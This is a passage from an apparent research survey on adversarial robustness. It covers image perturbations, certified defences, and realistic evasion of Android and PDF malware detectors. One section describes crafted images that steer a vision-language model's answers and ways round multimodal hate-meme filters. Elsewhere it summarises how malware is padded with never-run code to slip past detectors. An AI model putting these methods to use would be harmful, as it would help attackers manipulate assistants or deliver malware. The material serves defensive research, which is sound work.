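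Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding a distance that would fix this is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Under such a distance, every image would be closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different one. A program could then always classify a new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) replaces the norm with LPIPS, an approximation of how similar two images look to people. LPIPS compares how the images activate a neural network, using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. It matches those judgements better than a norm does, but it relies on the kind of model whose robustness is in doubt. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) shows that imperceptible changes can often switch which of two images such a metric rates as closer to a third.

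Human perception is less stable than the argument for norm balls assumes, and changes of the same size can affect it very differently. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people colour images for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. Random noise with an $L_2$ size of 30 did not affect people's answers, and changes of that size designed to fool an ordinary network had little effect. But when the researchers used an adversarially trained network to design changes of that size, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. They could also steer people towards a category of their choice, which people then picked 60% of the time, against 11% by chance.

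An $L_2$ size of 30 is far above what benchmarks use, but the customary $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 has a similar problem. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined a CIFAR-10 model that scored 73.71% under attack at that limit. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that the model got wrong, and the study classed 727 of them as invalid because these viewers could not reliably see the labelled object either. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class. The study estimates human accuracy on the full attacked test set at about 90%, assuming people could recognise every image that the model got right. Three people from the research team are a small panel, but the result suggests that the leaderboard counts some answers as errors when the attacked image no longer clearly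 shows the labelled object.

People can often see changes that fall within the usual norm ball. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports human trials in which people correctly identified altered images more than half the time at 4/255 and over 80% of the time at 8/255. The ball also includes some changes that alter what the picture shows, yet it excludes a one-pixel shift that almost nobody would notice.

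### Rotations, brightness and patches

A semantic perturbation preserves an image's meaning, however large the change is numerically. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested two of the simplest, rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width or height. They tried 775 combinations on each image (31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts) and counted the classifier as wrong if any of them fooled it.

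| Images | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under the worst rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 3% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 31% |

The attacker in this experiment needs no access to the model's internals, because a few random attempts were usually enough to fool the classifier. Gradient attacks reliably find near-worst cases inside norm balls, but here they did much worse than trying combinations of angle and position one by one, because the loss has many local maxima as angle and position vary.

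Engstrom and colleagues found that training against pixel changes did not solve the problem, since robustness to pixel changes was largely independent of robustness to rotations and shifts. Combining the two attacks lowered accuracy further than either did alone. Defences aimed at the transformations did better. The researchers trained a network on the worst of ten random transformations of each image, then took a vote of its predictions on several randomly transformed copies of the input. Their best ImageNet model reached 56% accuracy against the strongest attack, compared with 34% for a network trained only on random rotations and shifts.

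Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, report that random brightness changes within ±40% also cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy, from 74.4% to 21.8%. Gilmer and colleagues attacked the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained by changing the background pixels in any way while leaving the digit and its immediate surroundings alone. The digits stayed readable, but the classifier's accuracy was 0%. The changes were so large in every norm that a ball containing them would also contain images of other digits, so progress on the norm-ball problem is unlikely to stop this attack.

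Patches and stickers let an attacker change a small area by any amount. They can work on physical objects, but Evtimov and colleagues found that on video the model's answer is close to what the attacker wants in some frames, while in others the effect disappears. They suggest using this inconsistency to detect the attack. They also note that designing an effective patch takes knowledge of the model's internals, which makes it much more work than replacing an uploaded image with a different one.

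*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still lists realistic variation in images among the things norm-bounded changes cannot model. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large changes to an image that leave the classifier's answer unchanged, and calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes helps against them. The digit experiments by Tramèr and colleagues give some reason to expect it won't.

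### Certificates for transformations

A certificate can cover semantic perturbations if it describes them by what the attacker does instead of by how far the pixels move. A rotation changes nearly every pixel, but a single number, the angle, describes it. Li and colleagues write a transformation as $\phi(x, \alpha)$, where $x$ is the image and $\alpha$ the parameter, and look for a set $S$ of parameters such that

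$$h(x) = h(\phi(x, \alpha)) \quad \text{for all } \alpha \in S$$

where $h$ is the classifier. Trying every angle is impossible because there are infinitely many, so they adapt randomized smoothing. The classifier votes over randomly transformed copies of the image instead of noisy ones.

This works most directly when applying the transformation twice is the same as applying it once with a different parameter. Li and colleagues call such transformations resolvable. Brightness is an example. Adding 0.1 to every pixel and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3, if we ignore pixels that are already fully black or white. An attacker who brightens the image by $\alpha$ therefore only moves the centre of the random brightness changes by $\alpha$. The old and new distributions overlap as the noise clouds did in ordinary smoothing, but along one dimension. With Gaussian brightness changes of standard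 deviation 0.2 and a 99% vote, the earlier formula certifies any shift smaller than $0.2 \times 2.326 \approx 0.47$.

That range is very large in pixel terms. Adding 0.1 to all 150,528 numbers of a 224-by-224 colour image moves it an $L_2$ distance of about 39, more than Gaziv and colleagues needed to change what most people saw. The certificate can cover such a large range because it applies to only one direction.

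Rotation is harder because the rotated pixels don't line up with the old grid. The program has to interpolate, so two rotations of 10° don't give exactly the same image as one of 20°. Li and colleagues sample many angles, bound how much the image can differ between neighbouring samples, and use smoothing to cover the remaining error. They certified correct answers for 30.4% of ImageNet test images under any rotation within ±30°. This is a proven lower bound for rotation alone, so it isn't directly comparable with the 56% that Engstrom and colleagues measured under rotations and shifts.

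Later methods cover more transformations. *GSmooth* (2022) handles complicated ones, such as zoom blur and pixelation, by training a second network to imitate them and proving a bound for the imitation, so the guarantee depends on how faithful the imitation is. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) certifies robustness to blur, shifts, gamma correction (a brightness adjustment) and combinations of these. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) applies the same idea to radar images by generating views of the object from new angles and combining the classifier's votes on them. The method was more robust to attack than ordinary randomized smoothing with the same number of votes and more accurate on unaltered images, but it required more computation.

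These certificates describe a more realistic attacker than a norm ball does, but they cover only the transformations that somebody thought to include. For example, a proof of robustness to changes in rotation and brightness doesn't cover a sticker on the sign or a bag over it.

### When closeness does matter

AI assistants that accept images may give some attackers a reason to stay close to an original, which Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find an example of in 2018. Suppose an attacker alters an image to slant an assistant's answers and posts it online. The attack works only if someone comes across the image and passes it to the assistant, and visible distortion might stop them from doing so.

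*Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) measured how much this need for stealth weakens an attack. The attacks altered images to make MiniGPT-4, a model that answers questions about pictures, respond with a chosen sentiment. Without any attack, 8% of its answers were positive. Changes within an $L_\infty$ limit of 32/255 raised this to 44%, and less noticeable changes with an $L_2$ size of 6 raised it to 25%. For negative answers, the baseline was 16%, and the two attacks reached 32% and 20%. The less noticeable changes therefore still had some effect, but less than half as much.

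A norm ball fits this case better than it fits the stop sign, because the attacker controls the pixels and wants to hide the changes. But the person sees only the altered image and has no original to compare it with. The image only has to look innocent, which makes it a non-suspicious input in the terms of Gilmer and colleagues, rather than an indistinguishable one. The attacker can also choose the starting picture, trying many until one works well with a change that nobody would question. A guarantee that holds for most randomly chosen photographs wouldn't prevent that.

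Closeness to the original matters more when the viewer knows what the image should look like, as with a company's logo. It also matters when human operators watch the same images as the classifier. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* argues that the smallest changes are the most dangerous in that setting, because operators miss them. How much people miss depends on how long they look and whether they have reason to be suspicious. People in an experiment who know to look for altered images will probably catch more than someone scrolling through a news feed.

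An attacker trying to evade a safety filter for combined text and images may make small changes to an original, but doesn't have to. Delattre and colleagues tested their 2026 certificate on memes whose words and picture are harmless separately but hateful together. The certificate covers a limited number of word changes combined with an $L_2$ ball around the picture, so an attacker can't get past it by splitting a small change between the two. This improves on certifying each part separately. But someone posting a hateful meme only needs to get the message across, and can crop the picture or put the same words on a different one.

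## Attacks on real objects and their constraints

An attacker who edits files can do only what the available tools allow, and the edited file still has to work. Pierazzi and colleagues formalized these limits in a single account that covers images, programs and documents. It shows when an attack on a feature vector implies an attack on a real object, and it leads to a test for whether a certificate covers a given attacker.

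### Four constraints

An attack takes an object $z$ and applies a sequence of transformations, each of which turns one object into another. Call the whole sequence $\mathbf{T}$, so that the attacker ends up with $\mathbf{T}(z)$. The result has to satisfy four constraints:

- Available transformations. The attacker can use only operations from a set $\mathcal{T}$, such as adding code to an app or appending bytes to a file.
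- Preserved semantics. The object must still do what the attack needs. A set of automated tests $\Upsilon$ checks this by comparing $\mathbf{T}(z)$ with $z$.
- Plausibility. The object must look real to a person who inspects it, which takes a set of manual tests $\Pi$.
- Robustness to preprocessing. The changes must survive the automatic clean-up steps $\Lambda$ that a defender might run before classifying, such as compressing an image or deleting unused code. Formally, $A(\mathbf{T}(z)) = \mathbf{T}(z)$ for every step $A$ in $\Lambda$.

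The symbol $\Gamma$ stands for all four together, and $\mathbf{T}(z) \models \Gamma$ means that the result satisfies them. (The extended version of the work, from 2025, lists "absent artifacts" in place of the last one.)

Pierazzi and colleagues used the constraints to compare earlier attacks with one of their own. Five of the attacks show how much the constraints vary between kinds of object. The last column concerns side effects, which are feature changes the attacker did not seek.

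| Object | Changes available | How the attack keeps its purpose | Clean-up it survives | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Changing pixel values | A limit on the norm of the change | None considered | None |
| Voice recording | Adding noise | A limit on how loud the noise is | Extra noise and MP3 compression, but not playback in a room | None |
| PDF | Adding or removing parts of the file's structure | Running the file in isolation to check its malicious network activity | None | Almost none |
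| Source code (to disguise who wrote it) | A fixed list of rewrites that leave the layout alone | Each rewrite preserves behaviour | Removal of layout quirks | Almost none |
| Android app | Adding code from harmless apps | The added code never runs | Removal of unused code | Many |

For images, the norm limit is the test of both preserved semantics and plausibility. So the norm ball is one possible constraint, and it makes most sense where the attacker can set every pixel and somebody has to accept the result as the same picture.

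The constraints in the image row can't be reused for PDFs. *CaFA* (2025) points out that testing against realistic attacks in a new domain takes manual effort and expert knowledge of that domain. A norm requires neither, which probably explains some of its popularity.

### Side effects

*Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (Berger, Dvir and colleagues, 2022) gives an Android example of the inverse mapping problem, the difficulty of turning a chosen vector back into a working file. Changing a sensor's entry from 1 to 0 is trivial in the vector, but in the app it means deleting the sensor, which may stop the malware from working.

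Even when the attacker can build something close, the file usually differs from the plan. To add a call to an operating-system function, for instance, the attacker also has to supply valid parameters and import whatever the call depends on, and the detector may count those as well. If $x$ is the original vector and $\delta^*$ the intended change, the finished file has the vector

$$\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = x + \delta^* + \eta$$

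where $\eta$ contains the side-effect features, the changes that come only from keeping the object valid.

Suppose the toy detector's attacker wants to turn (2, 1, 1) into (2, 5, 1), which scores 2.5 and evades detection. But ordinary components now come only in packages of five, and each package also contains one suspicious call. The attacker can get no closer than (3, 6, 1). The intended change was (0, 4, 0), and the side effect is (1, 1, 0). The resulting file scores 4, so the detector flags it.

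The attacker can still evade detection by adding more packages. Each one changes the vector by (1, 5, 0) and the score by $2 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 5 = -0.5$. Four packages bring the score to 2.5. If the packages contained only two components for each suspicious call, each would change the score by $2 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 2 = +1$, so adding them would make the file look more malicious.

| What the attacker can add | Change in score per addition | Additions needed | Evading vector | $L_2$ distance |
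|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single components | −0.5 | 4 | (2, 5, 1) | 4 |
| Packages of five components and one suspicious call | −0.5 | 4 | (6, 21, 1) | 20.4 |
| Packages of two components and one suspicious call | +1 | Never works | None | None |

The first two attackers make the same number of insertions, although one moves the vector five times as far. The third can't evade the detector. The certified $L_2$ radius is 0.65 in every row because it depends only on the detector and the starting vector, so we can't use it to determine which of these attackers the detector stops.

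Researchers disagree about how well an attacker can predict side effects. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that, for software, computing the exact impact of side effects in advance is generally infeasible. Adding the same code to two programs can have different side effects, which may raise or lower the detector's score. The attacker therefore has to search, for example by mutating the object at random and using the detector's outputs to learn which mutations help, or by following the classifier's gradient with an approximate inverse of the feature map.

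*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi et al., 2026) found that predicting the effect of edits can work well if the edits are small. Its attack on Android detectors builds a matrix $E$ with one row per feature and one column per available edit. An entry is 1 if the edit adds the feature, −1 if it hides it, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying a linear detector's weights by this matrix gives each edit's net effect on the score, as in the package calculation above.

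In one example, an attacker is allowed a single edit. Hiding the feature that looks best by weight alone gains nothing, because that edit also adds another feature that cancels the benefit. A different edit works better, lowering the score by 0.5. For DREBIN, a well-known Android detector, simple text matching was enough to fill in the matrix.

### When a vector attack implies a real one

Constraints on objects lead to constraints on their feature vectors. If an attacker can add things to a file but not remove them, no feature that counts parts of the file can go down. Let $\Omega$ be a set of feature-space constraints that follow from $\Gamma$ in this way. The vector of every valid object satisfies $\Omega$, but other vectors may satisfy it too, because some parts of $\Gamma$ may have no counterpart in $\Omega$. For example, a requirement that the program be about as large as harmless ones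 may be impossible to express if the features don't record size.

Pierazzi and colleagues proved two theorems about how attacks in the two spaces are related. In the notation of the toy detector, which flags scores of at least $\tau$, the first is

$$\exists\, \mathbf{T}:\ \mathbf{T}(z) \models \Gamma,\ h(\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z))) < \tau \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \exists\, \delta \models \Omega:\ h(x + \delta) < \tau$$

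A real attack exists only if a feature-space attack exists under $\Omega$. To see why, suppose the attacker has built a valid object that evades the detector, and let $\delta$ be the total change in its features. The object satisfies $\Gamma$, and $\Omega$ contains only consequences of $\Gamma$, so $\delta$ satisfies $\Omega$ and is a successful feature-space attack.

This proof fails with a norm ball in place of $\Omega$, because nothing in $\Gamma$ implies that $\delta$ is small. No feature-space attack on the toy detector succeeds within the certified radius of 0.65, so if the theorem held for that ball, no real attack could exist. Yet the attacker with single components evades the detector at distance 4. Finding no attack in a norm ball rules out real attacks only if the attacker's constraints keep every vector inside the ball.

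The second theorem gives a sufficient condition. A real attack exists if a feature-space attack exists under $\Omega$ and the attacker can also produce every permitted change exactly:

$$\forall\, \delta \models \Omega\ \ \exists\, \mathbf{T}:\ \mathbf{T}(z) \models \Gamma,\ \varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = x + \delta$$

An attacker who controls each pixel of an image separately meets this requirement. The toy attacker with single components also meets it if $\Omega$ permits only whole-number increases in the component count. A corollary shows that attackers who have such control over only some features can restrict the search to those features, and whatever they find there can be built.

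For many attackers, the two theorems don't settle whether evasion is possible. If $\Omega$ only forbids removing anything from the toy file, the vector (2, 5, 1) is a successful feature-space attack, but neither of the attackers who add packages can build it. One of them can evade the detector in another way and the other can't, and we have to examine what they can build to find out which.

The first theorem has a counterpart that limits how harmless an attack can look. No valid object can look more harmless to the detector than the most harmless-looking vector that $\Omega$ permits. Side effects may leave the real file closer to the detection threshold than that vector, or move it back across the threshold so that the detector flags it.

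### The containment test

The contrapositive of the first theorem is useful to the defender because it shows that no valid object can evade the detector if no vector permitted by $\Omega$ does. A certificate proves that no vector in some set $S$ evades the detector, so it rules out evasion by valid objects if $S$ contains every vector that $\Omega$ permits.

Let $R(z)$ be the attacker's reachable set when the starting point is $z$. A certificate over $S$ proves that $h(x') \geq \tau$ for every vector $x'$ in $S$. When the attacker submits an object $z'$, the detector computes $h(\varphi(z'))$, and the proof applies to that score if $\varphi(z')$ is in $S$. The certificate therefore rules out every attack only if

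$$\varphi(z') \in S \quad \text{for every } z' \in R(z)$$

If any reachable object has a vector outside $S$, the certificate doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch it, though it may. When an attacker can choose among several starting points, the reachable set grows to include everything they can produce from any of them, and the test has to cover all of it.

A certificate can fit an attacker badly in two ways, and the more serious is to leave out objects the attacker can reach. The toy detector's ball of radius 0.65 leaves out every altered file, so it protects against none of the attackers in the table. If an attacker can add unlimited single components, no finite ball is large enough, because the reachable vectors extend along a straight line without limit.

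A norm ball can also include vectors that no reachable object has. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, but it can make a proof impossible. For the attacker whose packages contain two components and one suspicious call, the first package gives (3, 3, 1). Any ball that contains this vector also contains (1, 1, 1), so no proof is possible. But a certificate over the attacker's actual vectors is easy to prove. Each package raises the score by 1, so the score never falls below the original 4.5. This certificate covers changes of any size.

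A defender doesn't need to know the reachable set exactly. Any set that is certain to contain it will do, but it is hard to choose one small enough to allow a proof. The constraint "nothing has been removed from the file" holds for all three toy attackers, but it also permits (2, 5, 1), so it can't support a certificate even against the attacker who always fails. Certificates over specified transformations, such as image rotations, are one way to get closer to what an attacker does.

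Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, reaches a related point from the attacker's side. Rullo wanted to train detectors on new kinds of malware for which only a few samples exist, and asked whether an attack program could be relied on to supply more. For a malware sample $m$ and a detector $D$, let $\mathcal{V}(m)$ be all the variants of $m$ that keep its function. The feasible evasion set contains those that $D$ labels harmless:

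$$\mathcal{E}(m, D) = \{m' \in \mathcal{V}(m) \mid D(m') = 0\}$$

This set can be empty, in which case no attack method can succeed. It is empty for the third toy attacker if we count only the variants that attacker can build. Rullo also shows that even when the set isn't empty, no fixed number of attempts guarantees finding a member for every sample and detector. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that the set is empty, but a certificate that passes the containment test does.

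The argument shows that the set can be empty, but not how often it is. If $\mathcal{V}(m)$ includes complete rewrites of the program, the set is empty only if the detector catches every rewrite, which seems unlikely for real malware. An empty set is more plausible when the attacker has only a few tools.

### Evading an Android detector

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their account on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malicious. They attacked DREBIN, a linear classifier whose features record whether an app contains, for example, a particular permission or web address. They also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version that limits the size of each weight. This spreads the weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features to evade it.

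Even without an attack, the hardened Sec-SVM detected fewer malicious apps than DREBIN did, 4,108 versus 5,330 of the 5,952 in the test set. The experiment used only apps that the detector under attack had caught, since the others already evaded it.

The attacker in this experiment knew everything about the detector. They looked for features that the detector treated as signs of a harmless app, found real apps that had them, and extracted the relevant code along with everything it depended on. They then inserted each piece into a nearly empty app to measure its side effects, and discarded pieces that made the app look more malicious overall. Finally, they added the remaining pieces to the malware, starting with the most useful, until the detector's maliciousness score fell far enough.

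Each constraint shaped the design:

- The attack only added code, so it left the malicious part alone.
- The added code never ran, because it sat behind a condition that was always false. This was meant to preserve the app's behaviour.
- The condition was hard for an automatic tool to resolve, so a clean-up step would not delete the code as unused.
- The code came from real apps, and each piece could add at most one new permission, which could not be one that Android classes as dangerous. The aim was to keep the app inconspicuous.

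Every app that the attack managed to build evaded both detectors, whether the goal was barely to cross the threshold or to score like a typical harmless app. Building succeeded for 89.5% of apps in the easiest setting (DREBIN, barely crossing) and 73.3% in the hardest (Sec-SVM, with a score well inside the harmless range). The researchers blamed the failed builds on bugs in the tool that inserted the code and left those apps out of the success rate. Counting them as failures lowers the success rate from 100% to these percentages, which are still high enough to be a serious problem for the defender.

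Most apps took less than 100 seconds to modify, and none took more than about 33 minutes. Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, over 50 on average according to the researchers. But inserting one piece of code can change many features, and the apps that evaded Sec-SVM had similar overall statistics to those that evaded DREBIN. Most also stayed within the normal range for harmless apps. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features overestimated the protection Sec-SVM gives. Similarly, in the toy example, the second attacker moves the vector much farther than the first but makes the same four insertions.

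### Did the modified apps still work?

The researchers checked their apps by installing and starting them on a simulated phone. This is a weak test for malware, which often runs in the background. To test more strictly, Scano and colleagues ran each original app and its modified version on a real phone for four minutes while a program operated the screen. A modified app passed if it didn't crash, didn't run the inserted code, and made the monitored system calls that the original had made.

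They began by rerunning the earlier attack on 100 malicious apps. The published code built only four apps against DREBIN and none against Sec-SVM, and none of the four ran properly. The insertion tool couldn't work with the always-false condition. Fixing this let the attack build every app, but Android refused to run them because the tool had also added malformed code. A second fix removed that code.

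| Attack | Passed the basic installation test | Ran without fatal errors | Behaved like the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Same, after the first fix | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Same, after both fixes | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Scano and colleagues | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

(The paper's text gives 38 instead of 32.) The first row is weak evidence against the original findings, because the attack is sensitive to the versions of several Android tools and research code often stops working after a few years. The third row is better evidence. Even with the bugs fixed, about a third of the modified apps no longer made all the calls that the originals did, although the attack was designed never to change what the app does. Scano and colleagues suggest that the added conditions affected how the apps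 ran. Another published attack, ADE, did worse in the same test, with 8 of 50 apps behaving like the originals.

Side effects were also much larger than the earlier attack's estimates, which were 5.0 changed features per app against DREBIN and 13.3 against Sec-SVM. The finished apps had 20.7 and 26.6 changed features. Most of the excess came from supporting code that the tool imported automatically. On average the attack altered more than 900 components in an app and made the file 24% larger.

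The attack by Scano and colleagues makes smaller edits. It can add a single web address or permission without the surrounding code, and it can also hide things already in the app. It altered 8.6 components per app and increased the file's size by 0.17%. It evaded both detectors every time, changing an average of 1.0 feature against DREBIN and 6.2 against Sec-SVM. A pure feature-space attack needed to change the same number of features.

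So with these tools the attacker could set the important features almost independently, which is close to what the second theorem requires. The feature-space attack was a good guide to the real one here, but a poor guide with the cruder tools of the earlier attack, even though the detectors and their features were of the same kind. The gap between the two spaces therefore depends on the attacker's tools as well as on the feature map. In this test, hardening the detector meant the attacker had to change about six times as many features, but it didn't prevent any misclassifications.

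The attack also worked without inside knowledge, evading four kinds of detector with 94% to 100% of the apps on the same dataset after at most ten queries. On newer apps, it did equally well against two detectors but evaded a third with only 66% of apps, or 85% after 40 queries. An earlier query-based attack, AdvDroidZero, evaded DREBIN with 84% of apps on the first dataset after 40 queries. Scano and colleagues estimate that this falls to 48% if only apps that still work are counted. By the same count, the figure for their own attack falls from 94% to 86%.

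They also tested the apps against commercial antivirus products through VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with about 70 of them. On average, 27% of the products flagged the original apps and 13% flagged the modified ones. Signing the original apps with a new certificate, without changing the code, alone lowered the figure to 22%. About nine products on average still flagged each modified app, so a defender who blocks anything that several products flag would have stopped most of the modified apps.

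### Which constraints an attacker has to meet

Scano and colleagues accept that an attack needs feasible edits and a working result, but argue that robustness to preprocessing and plausibility should not be strict requirements. No learned malware detector they know of runs the clean-up steps that supposedly defeat simpler attacks. Finding unused code automatically is hard, and deleting the wrong code causes errors. Plausibility matters for fooling a human analyst, which is a different goal from getting past a detector. They note that Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real case where attackers need imperceptible changes, and that nobody had asked analysts whether apps with transplanted code look normal.

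The case for keeping the two constraints is that they make an attack harder to stop. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that features that a simple filter can remove are usually the first to change when a defender improves the model. They also note that antivirus companies often flag a program merely because its code is disguised, so an attack that relies on disguise may draw attention if used widely.

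Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. A researcher who wants to show that an attack is dangerous has good reason to meet all four constraints, because the attack will then work against more defenders. A defender who wants a guarantee should assume only the constraints that attackers must meet. Dropping a constraint enlarges the reachable set, so a certificate that covers the larger set still holds if attackers meet the dropped constraint anyway. A defender who runs a clean-up step $A$ can treat it as part of the feature map. The detector then computes $\varphi(A(z'))$, and the containment test applies to those vectors.

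Even preserved semantics is an ambiguous requirement. Rullo gives the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. A new version might insert its code into another running program and have that program encrypt the files. This version would fail a test that compares its system calls with the original's, but it would serve the criminal just as well. Strict tests are useful for measuring attacks because they keep broken apps out of the success rate, but a defender who used them to define the reachable set would leave out programs that real attackers could send.

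## Whether training on feature-space attacks stops real ones

The containment test helps only defenders who have a certificate, and most don't. They rely instead on adversarial training, which requires many attacked examples. A program can alter a feature vector in a fraction of a second, but altering a file without breaking it takes special tools and much more time. Defenders therefore often train on feature-space attacks as a proxy and hope that the trained model also stops attackers who edit files.

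In the toy detector, training on a feature-space attack can fail to stop a real one. Suppose the defender's feature-space attack removes one suspicious call from the malicious file, giving (1, 1, 1), which scores 2.5 and evades detection. Retraining has to raise that vector's score to 3, which it can do by increasing the weight on suspicious calls from 2 to 2.5. The original file now scores 5.5. An attacker can still evade detection by padding the file with ordinary components, but needs six of them instead of four.

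Training on padded files would instead teach the detector to give ordinary components zero weight. The file would then score 5 however much padding it had, so this attacker couldn't succeed. But a harmless program with two suspicious calls, eight ordinary components and no launcher, which used to score 0, would now score 4 and set off a false alarm.

### Four PDF detectors

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, tested whether feature-space attacks are a good proxy for realizable attacks, which yield working files. They hardened one detector against a feature-space attack and another against a realizable attack, then compared how well the two withstood the realizable attack. If the detector trained on the feature-space attack does much worse, that attack is a poor proxy.

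The realizable attack was EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects inside a malicious PDF. It breeds variants over up to 20 generations, keeping those that look more harmless to the detector. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious files, checks that each variant still behaves maliciously. The feature-space attack searched for a vector $x$ that minimises

$$f(x) + \lambda \, \|x - x_M\|_2^2$$

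where $x_M$ is the malicious file's original vector, $f$ is the detector's maliciousness score, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the attack penalises large changes. Hardening meant running the attack, adding the resulting vectors to the training data, retraining, and repeating until the attack found nothing new or a set number of rounds had passed.

Two of the four detectors, SL2013 and its successor Hidost, classify a PDF by which structural paths it contains. A structural path is a chain of references from the document's root to an object. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses content and metadata such as keyword counts and file size. PDFRate-R uses the actual values, while PDFRate-B records only whether each one is zero. The table gives the share of 100 malicious test files for which EvadeML failed to find an evasive variant. The last column concerns a refinement explained below.

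| Detector | Number of features | No hardening | Feature-space attack | EvadeML | Feature-space attack with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 | 16% | 62% | 96% | 87% |
| Hidost | 961 | 2% | 70% | 98% | 100% |
| PDFRate-R | 135 | 2% | 100% | 96% | Not defined |
| PDFRate-B | 135 | 100% | 100% | Not needed | 100% |

Training on feature-space attacks made the structural detectors considerably more robust, but about a third of the files could still evade them. Training on only 40 files attacked by EvadeML worked far better. For PDFRate-R, training on feature-space attacks worked slightly better than training on the real attack.

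Tong and colleagues conclude that the proxy works for content-based detectors. That conclusion rests mostly on PDFRate-R, because EvadeML never evaded PDFRate-B even before hardening. Discarding the exact counts had protected PDFRate-B as well as any training did, which surprised the researchers. Feature-space training also made three of the four detectors noticeably worse at catching unaltered malware at low false-alarm rates, and SL2013 lost accuracy too when the training attack was allowed larger changes.

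### Conserved features

Tong and colleagues blamed the weak results on attacks that no malware author could carry out. A PDF that runs a malicious script when someone opens it needs an object holding the script and something to trigger it. The feature-space attack could delete both at no special cost. They call a feature conserved if changing it by itself destroys the malicious function, and they identified such features by experiment:

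1. Delete each object from a malicious PDF in turn and run the result in the sandbox. If it still behaves maliciously, the matching feature isn't conserved.
2. Replace each remaining candidate with an object from a harmless PDF and run the file again. If the malicious behaviour survives, drop that feature too.
3. Combine the lists from many files. A feature leaves the final list, along with the features that depend on it, if it was dispensable in at least three times as many files as needed it.

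This left eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for PDFRate-B. Most concern scripts or actions the file performs when opened.

Statistics alone would not have picked out the conserved features. When the researchers forced a linear version of SL2013 to keep only its eight most useful features, just three were conserved. Many features separate malicious from harmless files because malware writers are careless. For example, they often leave out the document's author. An attacker can easily fix such oversights.

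The refined feature-space attack is the same as before, except that it cannot change the conserved features. Training on it raised SL2013 from 62% to 87% and Hidost from 70% to 100%. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary files less.

The toy detector suggests why a weaker training attack gives a stronger detector. If the attack is allowed to remove the suspicious calls and the launcher, it produces (0, 1, 0), which is also the vector of an ordinary program. A detector that learns to flag that vector will flag harmless software too. If the calls and the launcher are held fixed, the attack can only add ordinary components, which is what the real attacker does.

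The results depend on which features are held fixed during training. Fixing only the script-related ones, as an expert might have chosen to do, brought SL2013 to 100% robustness but Hidost to just 53%, which is worse than training with no restriction. Discarding everything except the conserved features is not enough either. A version of SL2013 that used only those eight features resisted EvadeML every time, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware even when the researchers allowed false alarms on 4% of harmless files.

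### Attacks that the defender did not train on

Structural detectors trained on EvadeML were more robust than those trained on feature-space attacks when both were tested against EvadeML. Tong and colleagues then tested them against five other attacks. The detectors trained on EvadeML often lost most of their robustness, while those trained in feature space mostly kept theirs.

The detectors differed most on MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add. Most of those hardened with EvadeML caught none of its output, while those trained with conserved features caught all of it. MalGAN produced only feature vectors here, but because it never removes anything, building the corresponding PDFs should be feasible for the structural detectors. Another attack, which made a malicious file resemble the most harmless-looking PDFs available, largely evaded the EvadeML-trained version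 of PDFRate-R but not the version trained in feature space.

One attack targeted the conserved features by exploiting a flaw in how PDFRate's software read certain names in the file, so that tags essential to the malware disappeared from the feature vector. A detector using only conserved features caught none of the resulting files. PDFRate-R caught 30% when trained on EvadeML and all of them with feature-space training. PDFRate-B trained with conserved features fixed caught 98%.

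So conserved features are ones that attackers usually can't change, but sometimes can. A defender couldn't base a certificate on them, because attackers could produce some files outside the set it covers. Training tolerates such exceptions better. The feature-space attack may alter any unprotected feature, so it probably covers many regions of feature space that other attackers use, whereas EvadeML repeatedly finds similar evasions.

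### Text, botnets and Windows malware

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar comparison on three quite different tasks. The table shows accuracy under a realistic attack for one dataset from each task.

| Task | Attack used in the test | Not hardened | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
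|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | PWWS | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25% | 75.35% to 76.83% | 95.24% |

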